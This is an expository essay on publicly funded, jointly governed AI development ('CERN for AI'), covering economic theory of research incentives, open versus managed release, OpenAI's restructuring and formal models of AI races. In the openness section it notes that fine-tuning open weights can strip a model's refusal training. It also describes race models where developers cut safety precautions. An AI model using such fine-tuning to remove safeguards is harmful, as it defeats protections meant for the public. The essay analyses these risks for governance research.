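# Shared public development as a way to govern dual-use general-purpose technologies

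## What shared public development is and what it is supposed to achieve

In shared public development, governments pay most of the cost of developing a technology and govern the work jointly with other parties, such as researchers, firms and civil society groups. The standard example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists and politicians now propose the same arrangement for artificial intelligence, usually under the name "CERN for AI", which covers several rather different plans.

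A handful of companies decide what advanced AI systems can do and who may use them, and those companies have to earn a return. Supporters of shared public development argue that a publicly funded body could work on problems that the market neglects, give away what it makes, and answer to more than one government. Stefania Bonaldi, who is responsible for innovation policy in Italy's Partito Democratico, argued in an October 2026 interview, Il Riformista's *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi*, that AI is a common good and that common goods need public infrastructure. Her argument combines an economic claim with a bet on what public laboratories can do, and the two need different evidence.

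### Terms

Export law defines *dual-use* narrowly. The EU regulation summarised in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* defines dual-use items as those, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The Luxembourg government's *Definition of dual-use items*, on Guichet.lu, gives the Ebola virus as an example, because medical researchers study natural strains that someone else could make into a weapon. A wider meaning is more useful for AI, since much of the worry concerns criminals rather than armies. In this sense, a dual-use technology is one whose civilian form also serves military, criminal or otherwise harmful ends. Governments disagree about whether advanced AI belongs in the category. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked) applied the term to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI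 Act does not use it.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives semiconductors as a historical example. General-purpose and dual-use technologies overlap a good deal. The EU's list of controlled dual-use items has headings for common technologies such as electronics, computers, telecommunications and lasers. A state can restrict a missile component with little effect on anyone else, but restricting computers also affects hospitals and banks.

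Economists call something a *public good* if it is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (it is impractical to keep others from using it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates this with the steam engine. The idea of the engine is a public good, while any particular engine is a private one. Whether the state provides a good has little bearing on whether it meets this definition. Excludability can change with law and technology. Patents can keep people from using an idea, and digital technology made it possible to restrict access to radio broadcasts that anyone with a receiver could once pick up. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, uses the term "excludable public good" for a good that costs nothing extra to share but that its owner can withhold.

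A trained AI model on a company's own servers is such a good, and publishing it makes it a public good in the full sense. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share, with *compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run models. Compute consists of physical chips, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. Bonaldi's inference therefore has a gap, because showing that an AI model could be free to all does not settle who should own the data centre, where much of the money goes.

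Three further terms describe how a developer shares its results. *Open release* means making them available to anyone, without charging a fee or checking who the user is. One example is BLOOM, a 2022 language model that works in 46 languages, which *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) cites for its open code and transparent training data. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps the training code and data private. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. *Managed access* means giving results only to approved users or only through a controlled service. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins, combines both methods. Anyone can send it queries through an API, a programming interface to a model that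 stays on its owner's servers, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use. BLOOM is one level below the most open, because its licence restricts some uses.

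### Four choices

Public programmes differ from one another, and from companies, in who pays, who decides, who does the work and who receives the results. The table compares five cases on these points: CERN; the Human Genome Project, which published the sequence of human DNA; the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; Intelsat in its original form, an intergovernmental satellite organisation; and a typical commercial AI laboratory.

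| Programme | Who pays | Who decides | Who does the work | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member states | A council of member states | Laboratory staff and visiting scientists | Anyone, through publication |
| Human Genome Project | Public agencies and a medical charity | The funders, with the main laboratories | Universities and research institutes in several countries | Anyone, through public databases |
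| Manhattan Project | Mainly the US government | The US government and army | State laboratories, universities and contractors | The US government |
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to their use | A board with votes weighted by investment | Mostly commercial contractors | Operators that pay for capacity |
| Commercial AI laboratory | Investors and customers | Directors and managers | Employees | Customers, or anyone if it publishes weights |

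Jointly governed programmes are not always open, as Intelsat shows, and publicly funded programmes may be neither open nor jointly governed. A programme can also split development between the public and private sectors. In October 2026, CERN and the French company Mistral agreed to build a model for particle physics together, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. CERN, a public laboratory, has the data, and Mistral has experience building large models. Neither has disclosed a budget.

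Newer ventures can be hard to classify. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have committed 800 million euros over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year over the same period, which would exceed the private contribution only if an hour is worth more than 1.60 euros. A consortium of states is to own the laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. It is still undecided who will receive the results. The founders say they support open science and also hope for spin-off companies,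 but their announcement does not specify a licence for models or weights.

### Four claims

Supporters of shared public development tend to present its benefits as a package. It contains at least four claims:

1. Public money changes the direction of development.
2. Open release increases the benefit that society draws from the results.
3. Shared governance restrains harmful use.
4. A public project can keep up with the frontier, that is, with the most capable systems in existence at the time.

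The claim about direction holds only if the institution builds things that companies would not have built anyway. A public laboratory that produced one more chatbot would spend public money without changing what gets built. Elliot Jones's essay on a CERN for AI, in the Chatham House collection that Krasodomski edited, names more promising candidates, such as tests of how robust a model is, tools for auditing, and datasets that reveal harmful biases. Companies might undersupply all of these. Some proponents want the institution to do only safety research and build no AI systems of its own. The claim about direction could then hold, and the claim about the frontier would not arise. But such an institution would need privileged access to the companies' best models, so it would depend on the firms its supporters want it to be independent of.

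Open release can be beneficial without any public money. DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published model weights, and Bengio and colleagues describe how people without the means to train a large model adapt an existing one to legal drafting, medical note-taking or a minority language. This is evidence for openness but not yet for public laboratories. The two are easily confused because the best-known public science projects were also open.

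The Manhattan Project is another case where some of the claims hold and others don't. Public money set its direction and it reached the frontier first, but it released nothing openly during the war and its purpose was to build a weapon. Public control does not by itself ensure restraint. The hope for *shared* governance is that a body answering to many states is harder for any one of them to misuse. Jones notes that CERN's founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation with its own legal privileges and direct contributions from governments, and he argues that this insulates it from political pressure to a degree that national laboratories cannot match. That insulation affects only what the institution itself does, so a company or state outside the agreement can still build what the members have decided not to.

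CERN is a poor guide to whether a public laboratory could keep up with the frontier, since no company was trying to build a larger collider. Bonaldi mentions estimates of 700 million to one billion euros a year for the early years of a European centre. Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of a single leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so that budget would pay for a few such models a year at most, even if the centre did no other work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A public laboratory that trailed the frontier by more than that would be releasing weaker models than companies already release openly, and the case for it would have to rest on other merits, such as open training data or support for languages that companies ignore.

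The claims also depend on one another. A laboratory can prevent harm by withholding a dangerous system only if nobody else offers an equivalent, so it must be at or near the frontier for this kind of restraint to work.

### Openness and dual use

If a public laboratory did keep up, its best models would be both the most useful and the most dangerous to publish. Anyone who has a model's weights can *fine-tune* it, that is, train it further on a comparatively small set of new examples. A hospital can do this to improve the model's medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefit and the misuse arise "by the same mechanism". Researchers are trying to make models that resist harmful fine-tuning but still allow the useful kind, so far without a robust result.

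Publication also ends the developer's control. Under controlled access, the operator of a model can monitor how people use it, slow or cut off a user, repair a fault, or withdraw the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. Once the weights are public, users alter them, combine them with other models and upload the results for others to alter again. The developer receives no reports of these changes, and the safety tests the original passed are weak evidence that the altered versions are safe. Hosting sites can take copies down, but this deters only casual users. The Centre for Future Generations observes that the EU regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, exempt software that is "generally available to the public", so publishing a model might exempt it from both.

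This creates a conflict between two parts of the package, joint governance and open publication. A council of states can decide what its laboratory builds and whether to publish the results, but it can't control how they are used after publication. The more open a programme is, the more it has to rely on restraint in choosing projects and on testing before release. CERN offers little guidance here, because its published physics is of so little use to an attacker that openness has created almost no security risk.

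Managed access is the usual compromise. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort these tools by level of risk and would make only the lowest level fully open. For the rest, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with lighter checks for those who use an API, where the developer can still monitor use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would likewise leave most models open and let only credentialed researchers download the riskiest, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who counts as legitimate. For example, users of GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, must provide an institutional email address, which can be awkward for a person who works outside a university or other institution. Carter and Butchello accept that security has to be weighed against fair access.

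Keeping model weights secret is not always safer. Open weights let more people look for flaws, although they may not find them, and for a model too weak to do serious damage, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk. The tension between openness and safety grows as models become more capable, so a release policy that suits one generation of models may not suit the next.

### Kinds of evidence

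No single kind of evidence covers all four claims. Economic theory identifies when companies will neglect something valuable, but doesn't measure how much they neglect. Formal models treat rival developers as players in a game and can establish what follows from given assumptions about speed or secrecy, but not whether those assumptions are realistic. Case histories show that an arrangement is possible and how it came under strain, but there are few cases, and successes are better remembered than failures. Natural experiments, which use an accident of history or policy to compare similar cases that were treated differently, come closest to establishing cause, though they are better suited to counting papers and products than to detecting attacks that did not happen. Research on misuse tries to estimate *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with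 existing tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that this is complex in practice and that a series of small additions can add up to a large one. Public AI programmes provide the most direct evidence, but the newest, EFAI, is expected to start operating only in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

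## Economic theory on commercial incentives and public provision

A standard argument in economics since about 1960 is that competitive firms spend too little on research, especially *basic* research, which seeks understanding rather than a particular product. The argument comes from two economists associated with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Richard Nelson made it in a 1959 article, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", and Kenneth Arrow made it in 1962. Their work is the usual starting point for the claim that public money changes what gets built, although it explains how much firms invest better than what they invest in.

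### Why firms neglect basic knowledge

Nelson observed that a basic discovery often has practical value in fields far from the discoverer's own, so the firm that pays for it can use only part of what it learns. Firms with many product lines can use more. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, repeat his example of Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in mind. Du Pont had such a broad business that it expected almost any breakthrough in the new field to be valuable, and the work led to nylon. In French company data from 2000 to 2006, Akcigit and colleagues found that firms with a wider range of activities spent a larger share of their research money on basic research.

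Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why firms underinvest in research. First, research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure, because a firm that collects money when it fails has less reason to succeed. Second, inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions. Suppose someone discovers that a certain metal resists heat. Another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery and in principle owes a payment for it, but no patent office could trace all such debts. Third, knowledge is non-rival, so any price above the cost of passing it on shuts out somebody who would have benefited, which means a patent rewards the inventor only by restricting use.

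Information is also hard to sell because a buyer can't judge its value before seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. These difficulties are greatest for basic research, which is used only as an input to more research. Arrow concluded that an ideal allocation of resources to research would need funding from government or some other body that doesn't base its decisions on profit and loss.

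*R&D is a Huge Externality*, an online essay, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that firms recover perhaps 2 percent of the value their new technologies create. A government recovers more because it can tax the whole economy, but it collects nothing on benefits that go abroad, so even a government has too little reason to pay for knowledge that other countries will use. This is an economic argument for several governments to share the cost, and it is strongest when they plan to release the results openly.

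### General-purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg extended the argument to technologies with many uses. Their model, in *General Purpose Technologies* (a 1992 working paper that they published in final form in 1995), has one developer and many sectors that buy from it. The developer chooses the quality of its technology, *z*. Each sector *a* chooses the level of its own technology, *T*ₐ. If *z* is the speed of a microprocessor, *T*ₐ might be the performance of the computers built around it. With *w* as the price of the general-purpose technology, a sector picks *T*ₐ to maximise

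πₐ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − Cₐ(*T*ₐ),

its gross return minus its research costs. The developer likewise sets *z* to maximise its profit on sales minus the cost of reaching that quality.

The key assumption is that the two kinds of innovation reinforce each other (∂²πₐ/∂*z*∂*T*ₐ > 0). When the underlying technology improves, a sector gets a higher return on its own research. Better applications in turn increase demand for the technology, which encourages the developer to improve it again. Electric motors are a historical case. They made power cheaper and also freed factory owners from grouping machines around the belts and shafts of a steam engine, but this second gain required redesigning the factories.

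When the parties only buy and sell at arm's length, each invests until its own extra gain equals its own extra cost. A planner would raise the quality of the general-purpose technology, *z*, until the extra gains of all the sectors together equalled the extra cost. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that the planner would choose a higher *z* and a higher technology level, *T*ₐ, in every sector, and that at least as many sectors would use the technology. Their proof assumes that the developer gains no more from a small improvement than its users do in total, which they consider plausible but not certain.

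They trace the shortfall to two externalities, or effects on others that a decision-maker ignores. The *vertical* externality arises between the developer and each user, since neither receives the full return on its own innovation. The *horizontal* externality arises among the sectors that use the technology. When one sector adopts it or improves its products, the developer has more reason to raise quality for everyone, but no sector takes that benefit to the others into account.

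Suppose an improvement costs 10 to develop and is worth 3 to each of five sectors, or 15 in all. Whether the developer goes ahead depends on the share of that value it can capture.

| Share captured | Developer earns | Each sector keeps | Decision at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 1.8 | Declines |
| 60% | 9 | 1.2 | Declines |
| 70% | 10.5 | 0.9 | Develops |
| 90% | 13.5 | 0.3 | Develops |

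If the developer's share of the gains is 40 percent, it declines to invest, and society forgoes a net gain of 5. At any share above two thirds, it invests without public support. Stronger patents could raise its share to that level, but users have to invest too, and a larger share for the developer leaves them less reason to do so. Suppose hospitals, one of the five sectors, could gain a further 2 from the improvement by spending 1 on reorganising their work. They will do so only if they keep at least half of that 2, which limits the developer's share to 50 percent. The developer needs at least 59 percent of the total gain, even counting its share of the hospitals' extra 2, so no single share makes both investments worthwhile.

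The horizontal externality appears when one sector drops out. If the developer's share is 70 percent, its income falls from 10.5 to 8.4, so it cancels the project and the other four sectors lose a combined 3.6. Uneven demand also limits the developer's income. If the improvement is worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the five sectors, the total is still 15, but a developer that must charge everyone the same price can earn at most 9, by charging 3 and selling to three sectors.

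Public provision avoids the pricing problem. If a government pays the cost of 10 out of taxes and releases the improvement free, users keep the whole gain of 15, and the hospitals reorganise. If the five sectors were in five countries, no single government would pay 10 for a gain of 3. Four governments acting together would gain 12, more than the cost, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

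There are cheaper remedies, however. At a share of 40 percent, the developer can break even with a subsidy of 4 or a large customer willing to pay 4 extra. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that the US Defense Department may have been such a customer for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, when it bought components well beyond the existing state of the art and bore some of the risk. They consider it a coincidence that this buyer was a government, since the Bell System and IBM also contributed directly to fundamental advances. Binding contracts between developers and users could also help, though each sector would prefer to leave them to other sectors. Their model therefore explains why the market may fail but does not establish that a public laboratory is the right response.

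It also assumes that what is good for the using sectors is good for society, which is doubtful for a dual-use technology. If the improvement in the example also enabled criminals to do damage worth 6, its net value would be 9, which is less than its cost of 10, but a developer with a 70 percent share would still build it.

### Too little, or the wrong things

Companies can spend a lot on research but choose projects that do society less good. Suppose two projects each cost 10. The first is worth 15 to society, and its developer captures 80 percent of that, or 12. The second is worth 30, but its developer can capture only 30 percent, or 9. A company will choose the first, although the second has four times the net benefit to society. A subsidy covering a fifth of the cost of any research would make both projects profitable, but the first would still be more profitable, so a company with only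 one team of engineers would still choose it.

Akcigit and colleagues found something similar when they estimated a model of the French economy. In the model, firms ignore 68 percent of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others. A planner would move money from applied to basic research without spending much more overall, because firms already do too much applied research. A uniform subsidy therefore helps little. The best policy in the model pays 49 percent of the cost of basic research and 11 percent of the cost of applied research. These figures depend on the model's structure, and firms could relabel applied projects as basic, although most of the gain remains even with a fair amount of mislabelling.

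Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo apply the idea of misdirected research to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019). They argue that companies put too much effort into automating existing jobs and too little into creating new tasks for people, such as teaching that adapts to individual pupils. One reason they give is that wages can exceed what labour costs society. If a firm pays a worker 20 an hour and the worker's next best use is worth 15, a machine that does the job for 18 saves the firm 2 but leaves society 3 worse off. They also blame tax systems that favour equipment over labour, and the influence of a few large companies on what researchers work on.

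This argument applies more easily to specialised products than to general models. The same language model can replace a clerk or help a nurse, and whoever builds the application makes much of that choice. A public laboratory that trained a general model would have less influence over the technology's direction than one that paid for teaching tools or medical datasets.

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments have long steered innovation and created markets, citing US public funding for the internet, satellite positioning and touchscreens. She thinks the state should set goals openly and take a share of the returns. Her examples show that public agencies can choose productive directions, but they are weaker evidence that agencies usually do, because a list of technologies drawn from a successful phone leaves out the public projects that failed.

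### Fragmented ownership

Garber and Romer write in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research* that governments have two basic tools for encouraging research. They can subsidise it or strengthen property rights over the results. In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that stronger rights could backfire. When many owners hold patents on the separate ingredients of a product, a developer needs all of them to agree, and the project may fail even though everyone would have gained from it. They called this the "tragedy of the anticommons".

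Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003), in *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, explain why licensing negotiations might fail in biomedicine. Bargaining with many owners can cost more than the product is worth. Universities, small biotechnology firms and large drug companies have different aims and habits, and nobody knows what an early discovery will be worth. Golden rice, a strain enriched with beta-carotene, involved as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property held by 31 institutions. If each institution independently had a 97 percent chance of agreeing to a licence, there would be only a 39 percent chance that all 31 would agree.

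A single owner can also obstruct research. The Wright brothers refused to license their aircraft patent, and manufacturers did not cross-license automatically until the Secretary of the Navy arranged it during the First World War. But such breakdowns are not inevitable. Most of the people Walsh and colleagues interviewed knew of no valuable project that had stopped because of patents on research tools.

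Both forms of obstruction can arise in AI. Copyright in training data belongs to a vast number of people, while a leading closed model belongs to one company. If a public laboratory released its own model, anyone willing to build on it would not need that company's permission. The laboratory would still need the copyright owners' permission or a legal exemption to use the training data.

### The case against public provision

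Arrow saw two difficulties with his conclusion. Governments would have to decide how much to spend and make sure that recipients spent it well. He hoped for little more than a rule of thumb for setting the amount, which was to spend more if past research had returned more than other investments. In the example above, officials would need to know that the improvement is worth 15 rather than 9. The people best placed to tell them work in the sectors that would use the improvement, and they have a strong incentive to exaggerate its value if taxpayers would pay for it.

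Charles Hitch, also of RAND, described the problem of efficiency in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies competing to sell the Army Air Corps a new combat aircraft built prototypes at their own expense, and the Corps tested them against one another. Later, when developing a new aircraft or missile could cost between half a billion and two billion dollars, the Air Force chose among drawings instead and covered the winner's costs. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and the winner then faced no competition. Hitch thought the waste was serious but had no ready alternative. Frontier AI is also expensive to develop, so a public programme would probably fund one laboratory rather than several rivals.

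In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that researchers often fail even to imagine the path that eventually succeeds, and that he and Arrow had not fully understood how deep this uncertainty goes. If he is right, progress depends on many people trying competing ideas. This favours open results, which let more people try, and counts against putting most of the public money into a single centre.

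Political interests also shape public research budgets. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, points out that Vannevar Bush, who made the case for peacetime federal science in 1945, had run the wartime research programme and feared losing the scientists he had recruited. Bush may still have been right. But an agency with staff and supporters is hard to close when its results disappoint, and a jointly governed laboratory also has to satisfy several governments about where the money and jobs go.

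Public money can also displace private money. If few people know how to train large models, a public laboratory that hires them raises salaries and leaves companies with fewer of them. But public research can make private research more productive. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing, argues that basic science helps firms avoid unpromising research and that universities train firms' future staff. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), an advocacy paper, cites studies finding that each public dollar led to 10 to 30 cents of additional private research spending.

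Competition may close a gap before a public programme is staffed. Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, because the monopolist's new profits replace old ones. For example, a monopolist that earns 8 and could earn 10 gains only 2, while an inventor with no existing profits could gain the full 10. Rapid competition can also pass benefits to users without a public plan. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that the price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent about fifteen years later, although military purchases had helped to start the industry.

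### Heavy private spending on AI

Companies now spend so much on frontier AI that nobody can justify a public laboratory on the ground that the market would leave frontier models unbuilt. But the theory never predicted that firms would spend nothing, and as the National Research Council points out, the existence of some private research does not prove that there is enough.

Part of the explanation may be that AI companies have found a way around Arrow's difficulty with selling information. A company that offers a model only through an API can let customers try it and then charge them for each use. Its share of the value may be well above the 40 percent in the example. Investors may also expect the total value to be far larger than the cost.

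Some of the spending may even be excessive. The National Research Council notes that a firm can profit by taking a rival's customers with an only slightly better product. If a company spends 10 on a new model that takes 12 in sales from a competitor but adds only 1 in value for users, the company gains 2 while society loses 9. Firms may also crowd into the same promising field, or pay heavily to finish a few months before their rivals. The Council judged that these effects probably do not outweigh the general tendency to underinvest, but it was writing about research as a whole, long before the current AI boom.

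High spending is therefore consistent with the claim about direction but doesn't prove it. The claim is strongest for research that would help every developer but that none could easily charge for, which may include the robustness tests and auditing tools that Elliot Jones suggested. Companies do pay for some of this work, partly to protect their own products and reputations. Supporters of a public laboratory would have to show that particular kinds of research remain underfunded even in a boom.

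### OpenAI's change of form

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among others, founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015 to try to build advanced AI without investors. The founders announced that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", that they would encourage staff to publish, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

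In March 2019 the OpenAI non-profit created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing and for attracting staff, and Microsoft invested a billion that July. This is roughly what one would expect from the incentive argument, since donors receive no share of the gains from a discovery, however large, and a commitment to openness does not reduce the price of computing time.

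OpenAI's retreat from openness is harder to attribute to money alone. A month before it announced the new company, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote in a 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, that he expected it to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Commercial interest and concern about safety were both reasons for secrecy, and the people explaining the change stood to gain from it.

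OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. It had proposed to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring removed the cap on returns and made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

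Governments can raise more money through taxes than OpenAI's donors gave, so public funding need not be as limited as philanthropy. But a public laboratory would face the same costs as OpenAI, and these have risen with each generation of models. With only a single founding grant, it could end up in the position OpenAI was in in 2019, needing either far more money or a less ambitious purpose.

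## Formal models of races, secrecy and disclosure

In race models, competition can lead developers to trade safety for speed. These models supply much of the theory behind the hope that shared governance restrains harm. But their conclusions differ on whether rivals should know more about one another and whether a leader should share what it knows, two questions a public laboratory would have to decide.

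### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

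A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, ability matters much more than cutting corners, because giving up all precautions adds only one point to a team's score.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues think AI research is close to this, because people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. In equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, both pick the same *s* and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* more than losing, so the gain is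 *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/2, because the team wins half the time and its AI is then more likely to fail. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

*s* = *μ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster, but either team could then gain by lowering its safety level.

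Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), so abler teams are more careful. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead. That is the most safety it can afford before the other team would gain by undercutting it. In both cases the chance of disaster is two thirds when *μ* and *e* are 1. The formulas in the paper also give these results:

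| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Lower enmity and a greater role for capability both reduce the risk. More teams usually increase it, except in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability. In those rows only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak.

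In this model, ignorance is never worse than knowledge. Whether teams that know their own capability should also know their rivals' depends on the other parameters. A strong team that would have felt secure may learn that a rival is close behind and take fewer precautions, or it may learn that it is far ahead and can be careful. The percentages show the direction of these effects but are useless as forecasts, since nobody can measure *e* or *μ*.

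### Merging teams

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects, which would leave fewer competitors and might also reduce enmity. In the table, going from five ignorant teams to two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 percent. Merging all the teams would remove the risk, because a single team is certain to win and so gains nothing by skimping on precautions. But this result depends on the assumption that rivalry is the only reason to skimp. A real joint laboratory might hurry because its funders want results, or take every precaution it knows of and still make a mistake.

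Partial mergers are more realistic, but they can backfire. Suppose five ignorant teams have an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* is 1, which gives a 60 percent risk. Three of them then merge, leaving three competitors. If enmity stays the same, the risk falls to 33 percent. If the merger frightens the outsiders and enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 67 percent. A laboratory founded by allied states to beat China could have this effect.

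### Luck and waiting

In the basic model the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

*m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

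When luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states are careful. Public information about capabilities is then safer than private information. Public information becomes more dangerous only when small leads are decisive, and in the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues the switch comes at *m* = 6. Two closely matched states that can see each other's capabilities have the most to gain from a small sacrifice of safety, but luck removes much of that gain.

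Some researchers expect races to become more decisive as the route to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing important results on fission. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would become riskier as the goal came closer. Secrecy has dangers too. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

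Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side is then responsible for less of the overall safety, so each has less reason to be careful. If winner and loser contribute equally, the risk in the two-team example rises from 50 to 75 percent. This strengthens the case for restraining everyone who is experimenting, including those unlikely to win.

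In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which states can wait. Knowledge accumulates over time, and in each period a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. Evenly matched rivals may choose the weaker version because it still gives them a fair chance of winning. A state that is somewhat behind can compete only with its newest and least understood technology, so it may gamble on it, and the risk falls if that state catches up. The laggard gambles only if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win. Otherwise it waits, and a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, as in the basic model when capabilities are public.

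Safety research can also increase the danger here. In one example with low enmity, states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on holding it back throughout. Research that reduced the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead them to deploy a version they might otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues conclude that delaying the sharing of a partial safety advance until the improvement is large is sometimes better. Very hostile states are more likely to deploy anyway, in which case safety advances do reduce the risk.

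### Knowledge in return for restraint

A bargain is impossible in a one-off race, since nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a race over many periods. Two states do research, each discovery brings some benefit, and failures along the way harm both states. At some unknown point a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", and the state that makes it wins a lasting advantage.

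The states can avoid a race by making a pact. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. In return, the laggard does no research. If either breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, and the leader need not worry about being overtaken.

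The size of the gap between leader and laggard can determine whether the pact holds. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides keep the pact when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. High stakes can make agreement easier. When they reduced the cost of losing the race in this example, no gap suited both sides, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

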